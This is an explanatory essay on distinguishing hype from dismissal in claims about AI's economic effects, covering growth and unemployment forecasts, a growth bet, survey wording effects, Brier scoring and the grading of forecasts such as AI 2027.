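# Separating AI's Transformative Potential from Hype, and Setting Policy While Its Effects Are Uncertain

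## What is claimed for AI, and what counts as hype

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually means computer systems that do work people otherwise do with their minds, such as translating a letter or reading an X-ray. Most of the current debate is about large language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then produce text, computer code and other material on request. Some of the people who build these systems expect them to change medicine, work and economic growth within years, while many economists expect much smaller effects. Governments have to write rules and budgets before anyone knows who is right.

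### The basic terms

A *capability* is something an AI system can do in a test. A program that can sort a shop's receipts into the right accounts has that capability even if the shopkeeper never installs it. *Adoption* is how widely and intensively people and firms use AI. A shopkeeper who runs the program every evening has adopted it more fully than a neighbour who tried it once.

People in this debate often confuse what AI could do with how it will be used. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists and other groups, warned respondents that the survey's scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting new systems into old workplaces could delay its use.

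*Productivity* is output relative to the inputs used to make it. *AI and the Economy* (2026) uses "productivity growth" to mean producing more value with the same or fewer inputs. If a bakery with two bakers and one oven finds a better schedule and goes from 200 loaves a day to 220, it has become 10 percent more productive. Economists also use a stricter measure, total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If the bakery doubles its staff, ovens and floor space and bakes twice as many loaves, its total factor productivity stays the same.

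*Gross domestic product*, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is the yearly change in it after removing inflation. A town that produced only haircuts, 100 last year and 103 this year, grew by 3 percent. The United States has averaged about that rate since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Differences between growth rates are measured in percentage points. A rise from 2 to 3 percent is one percentage point, but it is also a 50 percent increase in the growth rate, so a speaker can make the same change sound bigger by quoting the second figure.

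A *general-purpose technology* spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Homes first used it for lighting, and once they were wired, there was a market for electric refrigerators and washing machines. A dishwasher is useful but isn't a general-purpose technology, because it does only one job.

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to the industrial revolution's. A chatbot that saves an office worker an hour a week does not qualify. But definitions vary widely, so calling AI "transformative" can be a modest claim or a very large one. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), collects a range of definitions. The loosest cover reorganisations of industry that AI has already caused. The strictest require AI to do most of the world's full-time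 jobs or account for more than half of all wages.

### Hype and dismissal

"Hype" also has several meanings. When CFG interviewed specialists and read the literature, some people used the word for start-ups whose valuations had outrun their profits, and others for companies that put an AI label on products that make little use of AI. Some scholars meant a collective mood of anticipation, and others meant any claim about AI's performance that lacks rigorous support.

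A narrower definition is more useful for judging a particular claim. Hype is the part of a claim whose stated size, date or certainty goes beyond what the evidence supports. Suppose someone claims that AI will halve hospital paperwork within a year, but trials in a few hospitals found a cut of 15 percent, and hospitals usually need three years to install new software. The claim gets the direction right, but it overstates the size, sets the date too early, and uses the word "will", which expresses more certainty than a few trials can justify. A health ministry would still want to know what the evidence does support, which is that AI probably reduces paperwork by around 15 percent over several years in hospitals like the ones in the trials.

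Dismissal is the opposite error, rating a claim lower than the evidence warrants. A critic who replies that AI does nothing for hospitals puts the size of the effect at zero when the trials found 15 percent. Dismissal can also concern the date ("not in our lifetime") or the certainty ("everyone knows it is a fad").

In both cases, the claim should be judged against the evidence available when it is made. A gambler who says he is certain to win has overstated his odds even if he wins. Similarly, whether a forecast comes true does not determine whether it was hype. The speaker's motives don't determine it either, since a salesman may be right and a disinterested professor wrong.

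Hype about a technology also doesn't show that the technology is weak. CFG found inflated valuations and misleading labels in the AI industry, but also substantial revenue at the leading companies and clearly demonstrated abilities, such as mathematical reasoning and predicting the shapes of proteins. "Is AI hype?" is therefore a poor question, because the answer differs for each claim.

### How far apart the claims are

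Estimates of AI's effect on economic growth differ widely. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The median economist in a survey by Karger and colleagues expects US GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent typical of official and private forecasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year "may be possible". An economy doubles in about 28 years at 2.5 percent growth, in about seven at 10 percent, and in less than four at 20 percent.

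Acemoglu's figure is the addition to productivity growth from AI alone, while the other two are growth from all causes. Even after subtracting a 2 percent baseline, the low end of Amodei's range is 8 extra percentage points a year, on the order of a hundred times Acemoglu's figure. Part of the gap arises because Acemoglu works from existing estimates of which tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each, while Amodei has in mind a far more capable kind of system.

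### Who holds which view

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He expects that once it exists, biology will make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing and CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that a shortage of talent limits progress. Many of the discoveries also came late. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria carry CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit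 genes. He concludes that with far more talent, such discoveries could come ten times as fast. He doubts that they could come a hundred times as fast, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He calls his estimates guesses.

The better support for the laboratory leaders' view is the trend in AI's abilities. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that AI's cognitive abilities have risen smoothly while public opinion swung between excitement and disappointment. He adds that AI already helps to build its successors and may be only one or two years from building them autonomously. If that happens, today's systems are a poor guide to what a government will face in five years.

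The conditions on such forecasts are easily dropped when the forecasts are repeated. In a video for Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, Amodei said that AI could make four diseases no longer major unsolved challenges for medicine in less than ten years. Elias Mercer pointed out in EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* that the 2024 essay had made its timeline conditional on the arrival of powerful AI. A person can also expect enormous effects without wanting them quickly. Two months before the video, Amodei had told CBS News that the "exponential" pace was a warning sign and a reason to slow down.

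Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) map the whole dispute on two axes in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026 when they announced a research organisation called STABL. The vertical axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis shows how seriously the person takes bottlenecks, such as regulation and the habits of organisations, which slow the path from a capable machine to a changed society.

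Kapoor and colleagues put technological determinism at the top left, high on potential and low on bottlenecks. This is the belief that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will remove the bottlenecks. They attribute it to many AI chief executives and to some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to slow the technology down because they too think it decides everything else. People at the bottom right treat existing professions and rules as fixed and think technology must adapt to them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves at the top right, where both the potential and the bottlenecks are taken seriously, and find few others there.

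Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. An opponent replies that clinical trials take years, however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues think the reply is correct but that people stop there too early. They would also ask whether drug testing can be made faster, for instance through computer simulation or different regulatory procedures.

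Amodei fits only partly in the top-left corner. He lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including scarce data, legal requirements and the speed of the physical world, and he rejects the idea that AI could remake the world in days. The disagreement is about timing. Amodei expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around many of the obstacles within years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect transformative effects to take decades. They separate inventing AI methods from developing products and from adoption, and argue that each step has its own speed limit. They count electricity as a "normal" technology too, so the word is not meant to play down AI's importance. The best reason for their view is that earlier general-purpose technologies spread slowly, and many of the economists in the survey by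 Karger and colleagues reasoned the same way.

The defenders of existing institutions, at the bottom right of the chart, work to limit AI's use and protect professions and procedures from disruption. Their best reason is that established procedures catch mistakes. *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026), a University of Michigan policy brief, urges public bodies to be cautious but doesn't defend every existing practice. It cites predictive software that gave discriminatory and wrong results in hiring, lending, criminal justice and child welfare, and adds that the opacity of such software can make its errors harder to spot. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object when preservation becomes a goal in itself, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. People can also value institutions and want them changed.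 Most of the technology experts who answered a survey for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026) wanted institutions to lead the response to AI and to change radically as they did so.

Other critics reject the terms of the debate. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the phrase has never named a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and colleagues coined it for a grant proposal, and Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, regards it as a marketing term from the start. It now covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, face matching, machine translation and chatbots. She argues that putting them under one name creates the illusion of a single flexible learner. She also recalls the "AI winters", when funders withdrew after researchers had promised too much; critical official reports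 in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973 preceded two of the cuts. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi take a related position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), tracing much of the debate to the science fiction of the 1990s.

Bender's argument is strongest as a rule for judging evidence. Success at predicting protein shapes is no reason to trust a chatbot's legal advice, and anyone who hears that "AI" can do something should ask which system did it. The argument is less convincing as a reason to expect little from the technology. CFG notes that a single current model can handle text, code, images, audio and video, so the impression that AI is one system with many uses no longer comes only from the label. The AI winters show that earlier researchers overpromised, but whether current researchers are doing the same has to be judged on current evidence.

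### Two ways for policy to go wrong

A government can prepare for a transformation that does not come or guard against a danger that does not exist, but it can also fail to act when the transformation or danger is real.

Acting on a false alarm can be wasteful. Coyne warns that public bodies that adopt AI too soon may end up with expensive tools that perform badly or do not suit their purpose. People can also miss out on benefits, as when a city keeps out vehicles that would have caused fewer crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence. They argue that such measures will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Its harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and controls aimed at a superintelligence would do little to reduce them.

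A government that ignores a correct warning may lose time it cannot get back. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, decades of progress could happen in years if each advance that speeds up AI research also helps to produce the next, though experts disagree about how likely this is. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Help for particular groups of workers may be enough if AI spreads slowly and unevenly, as Karger and colleagues note in their review of earlier research. Rapid and broad automation may require tax and redistribution reforms on a scale never seen in peacetime, and a legislature that had prepared only retraining courses would start drafting them after the jobs had gone. Inaction can also delay benefits. If AI does produce effective drugs much faster and nobody has improved the trial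 system, patients will wait for treatments that already exist.

Hype can lead a government to do too much or too little. An exaggerated warning about job losses may lead it to spend money on a crisis that never arrives, while an exaggerated assurance that a system is safe may lead it to ignore a true warning. Officials can also make either mistake by dismissing claims about AI. They may leave people exposed to a danger they underrate, or ban something useful because they underrate its benefits.

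## Restating a claim so that it can be checked

To judge whether a claim about AI is hype or too dismissive, a reader needs to know how large an effect the speaker expects, by when, and with how much certainty. Many claims leave out at least one of these. "AI will replace accountants" could mean that a tenth of accountants lose their jobs by 2040, or that all of them do next year.

### Five details and a chain of links

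A restated claim should specify the quantity that the speaker expects to change, the place, the date, the probability and the conditions. A complete version of the claim about accountants might be "With a probability of 60 percent, Britain will have at least 30 percent fewer working accountants in 2032 than in 2026, provided that AI systems keep getting cheaper." Anyone with the employment statistics could check that in 2033. If the speaker left out a detail, the restatement should leave it blank or list the plausible readings, rather than pick the wildest one, which is easy to ridicule, or the mildest, which is hard to fault.

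Next, split the claim into the links between a capable machine and a changed economy. For the accountants, there are five:

1. AI can prepare a set of accounts.
2. It does so reliably and cheaply enough to be worth using.
3. Accounting firms adopt it.
4. Those firms employ fewer people, or do more work with the same staff.
5. Enough firms do this to move the national figures.

Each link needs its own evidence. A test score shows only that AI can do the task. Error rates and prices help show whether it is worth using, surveys of firms help show whether they have adopted it, and payroll records help show whether staffing has changed.

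*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a coarser division into three stages: a capability exists, companies deploy it, and society measurably changes. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage, and economists the third. So both may be right if a computer scientist expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work) by 2030 and an economist expects no major effect on jobs until 2045.

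A whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each of the five links has an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the chain has about a 33 percent chance (0.8 to the fifth power). Firms are more likely to adopt AI if it has become cheap and reliable, so someone who multiplies the chances of each link taken separately will get too low a figure and may dismiss a sound claim.

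The last step is to note which links the speaker has evidence for. A link without evidence may still be true, but the speaker has not yet given a reason to believe it.

### Unemployment of 10 to 20 percent

Amodei's warning about entry-level white-collar jobs, published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025), also covered unemployment. Axios paraphrased him as saying that AI "could" wipe out half of those jobs and "spike unemployment to 10-20% in the next one to five years". In the passage that quotes him directly, Amodei imagines a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10 percent a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". Axios calls this "one very possible scenario". Taken literally, that 20% includes people who are not looking for work, whom the unemployment rate leaves out.

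The claim is about the unemployment rate, evidently in the United States, since Amodei was addressing its government. The window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. He gave no probability, and "could" is compatible with 5 percent or 50 percent. The main condition is that AI keeps improving quickly. The outcome also depends on how governments and companies respond, which makes the claim harder to check. Amodei hoped his warning would make them prepare, and if they do, unemployment may stay low for that reason.

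The claim also needs to specify a cause and a duration, because a recession unrelated to AI could push unemployment above 10 percent, and a single bad month is very different from a lasting rise. A checkable version, with a probability that only Amodei can supply, would be "US unemployment will average at least 10 percent over some twelve-month period ending by May 2030, mainly because of AI, with a probability of ___."

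The warning's upper figure of 20 percent unemployment is probably also a bigger claim than its claim about entry-level jobs. US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, so reaching 10 percent would require another 5.8 percent of the labour force to be out of work. If half of all entry-level white-collar workers lost their jobs and none found other work, unemployment would rise that much only if the whole group made up about 12 percent of the labour force. For unemployment to reach 20 percent, the group would have to make up almost a third of the labour force. Reaching 20 percent would therefore probably require heavy job losses among experienced or manual workers too.

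Amodei's evidence was strongest for the first link. Anthropic had just released models that, according to Axios, could write code at near-human levels. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides later evidence for the trend. In that study, experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's attempts at text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in spring 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend lasts, the rate will reach 88 to 97 percent for most such tasks by 2030. But success means only "minimally sufficient quality", and the study covers only tasks that a language model could attempt. An employer who has to catch the failures may not save much.

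There is less evidence for the later links. Axios had spoken to scores of chief executives and wrote that all of them were working out when AI could displace workers, which shows intention. Anthropic's own research at the time found that people mainly used AI to help with their jobs. Axios listed job cuts at Microsoft, Walmart and the security company CrowdStrike as evidence of changed staffing, but it quoted only CrowdStrike, which cut 500 jobs, as citing AI. It also reported that companies were holding back job listings until they knew whether AI could do the work. If so, hiring can fall before companies adopt AI, and the links need not occur in order. Axios gave no calculation for the national figures, only the expectation that employers would replace people en masse "almost overnight".

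Amodei's later statements have varied. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". By May he was stressing that automation can increase the demand for work, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. If AI does 90 percent of a job, Amodei said, people do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. This changes the staffing link but not the earlier ones. Suppose each member of a law firm's staff can handle ten times as many contracts. If lower prices bring in ten times as many contracts, the firm keeps everyone. If they bring in only five times as many, it needs half the staff. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause a "big disruption" before demand catches up.

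In June Amodei said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". A month later Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had not materially raised US unemployment and that he did not expect it to do so noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (2026) reports both statements. It quotes no later remark from Amodei that gives a new rate or date, so the original forecast period is still running.

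The warning was defensible as a statement of what was possible, but as a forecast it went well beyond the evidence available in May 2025, because the last three links rested on little more than executives' plans. Low unemployment in 2026 counts somewhat against the early part of the window, but a critic who says that it refutes the warning is treating a claim about what could happen within five years as a prediction of what will happen within one.

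### Growth of 10 to 15 percent a year

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, examine another of Amodei's claims, that AI could push growth to roughly 10 to 15 percent a year. The two economists advise first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate this requires.

Income that grows at an annual rate *g* for 15 years ends up at (1 + *g*)^15 times its starting level, so the annual rate is the fifteenth root of that multiple, minus one. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold increase requires 16.6 percent.

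| Growth per year | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7 percent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10 percent | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15 percent | 8.1 times | 66 times |
| 16.6 percent | 10 times | 100 times |

So the claim implies that if the growth lasted 15 years, the economy would produce between four and eight times as much as it does now. Moll and Imas suspect that most people would choose much lower growth rates if they thought about it this way. They also point out that growth would not jump overnight, and a slow start raises the rate needed later. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, income must then grow about 6.1 percent a year for ten years to double by year 15.

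The arithmetic shows how large the claim is but doesn't refute it. Moll and Imas say that standard growth theory doesn't rule out double-digit rates. They also accept the first link, since they think AI's capabilities are already exploding. They doubt the later links, where they identify five assumptions that would all have to hold. They consider 4 to 5 percent growth a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

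Amodei's claim still lacks a start date, a duration and conditions. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, offers an example of a possible condition. In its model, US growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030 if AI is then doing almost half of today's cognitive work. In its "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Someone who doubts the 15 percent figure can now say whether they doubt that AI will do that much work or that doing it would raise growth that much.

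### A bet on growth

In August 2026 Moll turned the disagreement into a bet. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and Moll's side staked $240,000. At those odds, betting on fast growth breaks even on average if the probability of such growth is 20 percent. Presumably MacAskill's side thinks it is at least that likely and Moll's side thinks it is less likely.

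The bet's terms specify the official data series and compare each quarter with the highest level reached a year or more earlier, so that recoveries from recessions don't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and rose to 99 a year later, it would have grown by 16 percent in that year, but nobody would have won, because it would still be below the old peak. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If growth is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the government's third estimate. Revisions after settlement don't reopen the bet.

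The bet's precision makes it narrow. It tests only the last link, so a win for Moll would not show whether AI lacked the ability or firms were slow to use it. It also tests only for explosive growth. MacAskill's side would lose even if income per person rose by 10 percent a year for seven years and nearly doubled. Nearly all of Amodei's range of 10 to 15 percent lies below the threshold, so he could be right and they could still lose the bet.

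### How restatements go wrong

A dated prediction is hard to check if it doesn't define the event. One prediction in the 2026 State of AI Report reads, in full, "AGI 2027." By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same post gives a different standard, top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

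A forecast's definitions can also change when other people summarise it. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, the median respondent expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes this as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, seemingly including physical tasks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. A machine that cannot do physical work such as plumbing could meet the second definition but not the first.

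A restatement can also easily drop a claim's conditions. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 as the date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. The panel's answers therefore imply a chance of roughly 40 percent (half of 80) that AGI arrives by 2050, not the 50 percent a reader would report after overlooking the condition.

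Headline writers often change "could" to "will". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO predicts 20% unemployment from AI* presented the top of a range of possibilities as a prediction. Some speakers mix predictions with possibilities. In a post that ForkLog quoted in December 2025, Elon Musk wrote that double-digit growth "is coming" within 12 to 18 months and that triple-digit growth "is possible" in about five years. The first claim is a forecast with a deadline in mid-2027, and the second is much harder to prove wrong.

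A scenario describes what would follow from certain assumptions, which its writers may not consider likely. Korinek and colleagues present their 15 percent growth as one of three illustrations, so calling it a forecast would be wrong. In that scenario, nearly one in five *cognitive* workers is unemployed, which is a smaller claim than nearly one in five of all workers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) likewise keep the AI 2027 scenario separate from their own forecasts.

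Survey answers can move by decades with the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted in October 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. The survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when this would be true of every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

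Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date for full automation of labour to the need for economic deployment. But both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. They note that the researchers asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The gap between the two dates also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds, so it is unlikely to result from one unusual sample.

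The format of the question mattered too. The 50 percent point for tasks was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues gave respondents a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they gave the years and asked for probabilities. The 2023 answers are too old to use as a current forecast. Anyone who quotes such a survey should give the exact question and, if there were several versions, the answers to each.

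A figure that looks like a probability may be something else. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of the panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute's report at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist could be certain that 23 percent of colleagues would say progress had been rapid and still think that rapid progress had almost no chance of happening. The institute restored the original wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

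## Checking the forecaster's record and incentives

Once a claim has a date and a defined event, anyone can check it when the date comes. A track record of many such claims helps a reader decide how much weight to give a forecaster's next one. Reputation is a poor substitute for that record. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). They could not all be right, and their credentials didn't show who was. Tetlock and his collaborators later scored people in forecasting tournaments and called the most accurate two percent "superforecasters", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

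### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for a forecast with a probability is the Brier score. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the probability, and square the result. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance will get one of two scores:

- If it happens: (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04
- If it doesn't: (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64

The overall score is the average over many questions. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80 percent, and says so, expects to score 0.16 (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64). Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.20, because the forecaster would have a one-in-five chance of getting the worst possible score, 1.

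Forecasters' scores are comparable only when they answer the same questions, because anyone can score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen next week. Another check is whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent chance happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The study found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but had systematic biases in some highly consequential areas.

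A prediction like "AI will transform radiology" can't be scored as written because it doesn't define an event, and its author can claim success in almost any future. A grader who scores it anyway has to choose an interpretation, and that choice may determine the grade. In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected open-source AI to fade while American companies kept a lasting lead. Two years later, downloadable Chinese models were only about three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. A scorecard from mid-2026 took the prediction to mean that open models would stop mattering, and correctly marked it wrong on that reading. The prediction was right if it meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary. Of the essay's seven other main predictions, the scorecard rated three as on track, two as open (including AGI by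 2027), and two as too early to grade.

### Surveys with known outcomes

In a survey for the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast how AI would progress in 2025. They were mostly early in their careers, and most expected very powerful AI soon. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. The first four rows below are benchmark scores.

| Question | Level when they forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
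|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Fixing real software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

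The forecasters were nearly exact on mathematics, too high on the software test and too low on cybersecurity. They underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, which explains only part of the error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome. A forecast of no change in public concern would have been more accurate than theirs.

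The survey also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median answers were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65 percent for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the median forecasts a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are too few to show much about skill, but the biggest error reflects forecasters' doubt that AI could meaningfully help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

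Superforecasters have better general forecasting records than subject experts, but they did worse on AI in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts, and 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes by 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening that soon at 2.3 percent and experts at 8.6 percent, for Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that across four tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

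Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than an individual's forecast.

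The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began forecasting in 2025, and some of its questions already have answers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several of its forecasts with the outcomes. Todd, a panellist who had argued that AGI was quite likely by 2030, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on the hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, and most panellists predicted less. AI scored 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

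AI Digest's respondents forecast the 2025 mathematics score almost perfectly. Months later, most LEAP panellists forecast a lower score for 2026. So the result was foreseeable, at least to people who followed AI closely and took its recent trend seriously. But Todd's comparison isn't a full audit of the panel, because he chose which questions to discuss and gives no Brier scores.

A forecast can also score reasonably well even if its author is surprised by the timing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution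 stands, the median expert's forecast earns a Brier score of 0.16. Todd had given a 7 percent chance that this would happen by the end of 2027, which would score about 0.86. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for such a result was about 2054.

### Grading a scenario and an annual list

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and soon becoming superintelligent. In February 2026, the group published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compares the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 with what happened. The group calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario, grouped the results by subject, and averaged the groups. It found that progress had run at about 65 percent of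 the predicted pace. At that speed, a development that the scenario puts 12 months ahead would take about 18 months.

Counting every prediction equally raises the mean to 75 percent, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which the group considered less informative than AI's abilities. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but the best score on the software test in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, below the scenario's 85 percent.

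By August the group put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and Kokotajlo used 75 percent in his own forecast. The rise from 65 percent doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the update dropped the older benchmark and computing predictions from the calculation. The scenario's largest numerical error was to overestimate public attention to AI. It also wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026.

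In November the same group reported that AI had sped up AI progress more than it expected. Using estimates from the research organisation METR, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had made AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, five months ahead of the scenario. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent. If METR's estimates are right, the group's August forecasts were too cautious, even though many people had considered the group too excitable.

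The grades also depend on what the scenario was meant to represent. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives 2027 as its authors' modal, or single most likely, year for AGI, and says their medians were somewhat later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance in each other year. The mode is 2027, but the median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, could easily be 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one co-author suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four-fifths of the futures they considered, so progress at 65 or 75 percent of its pace is still fast.

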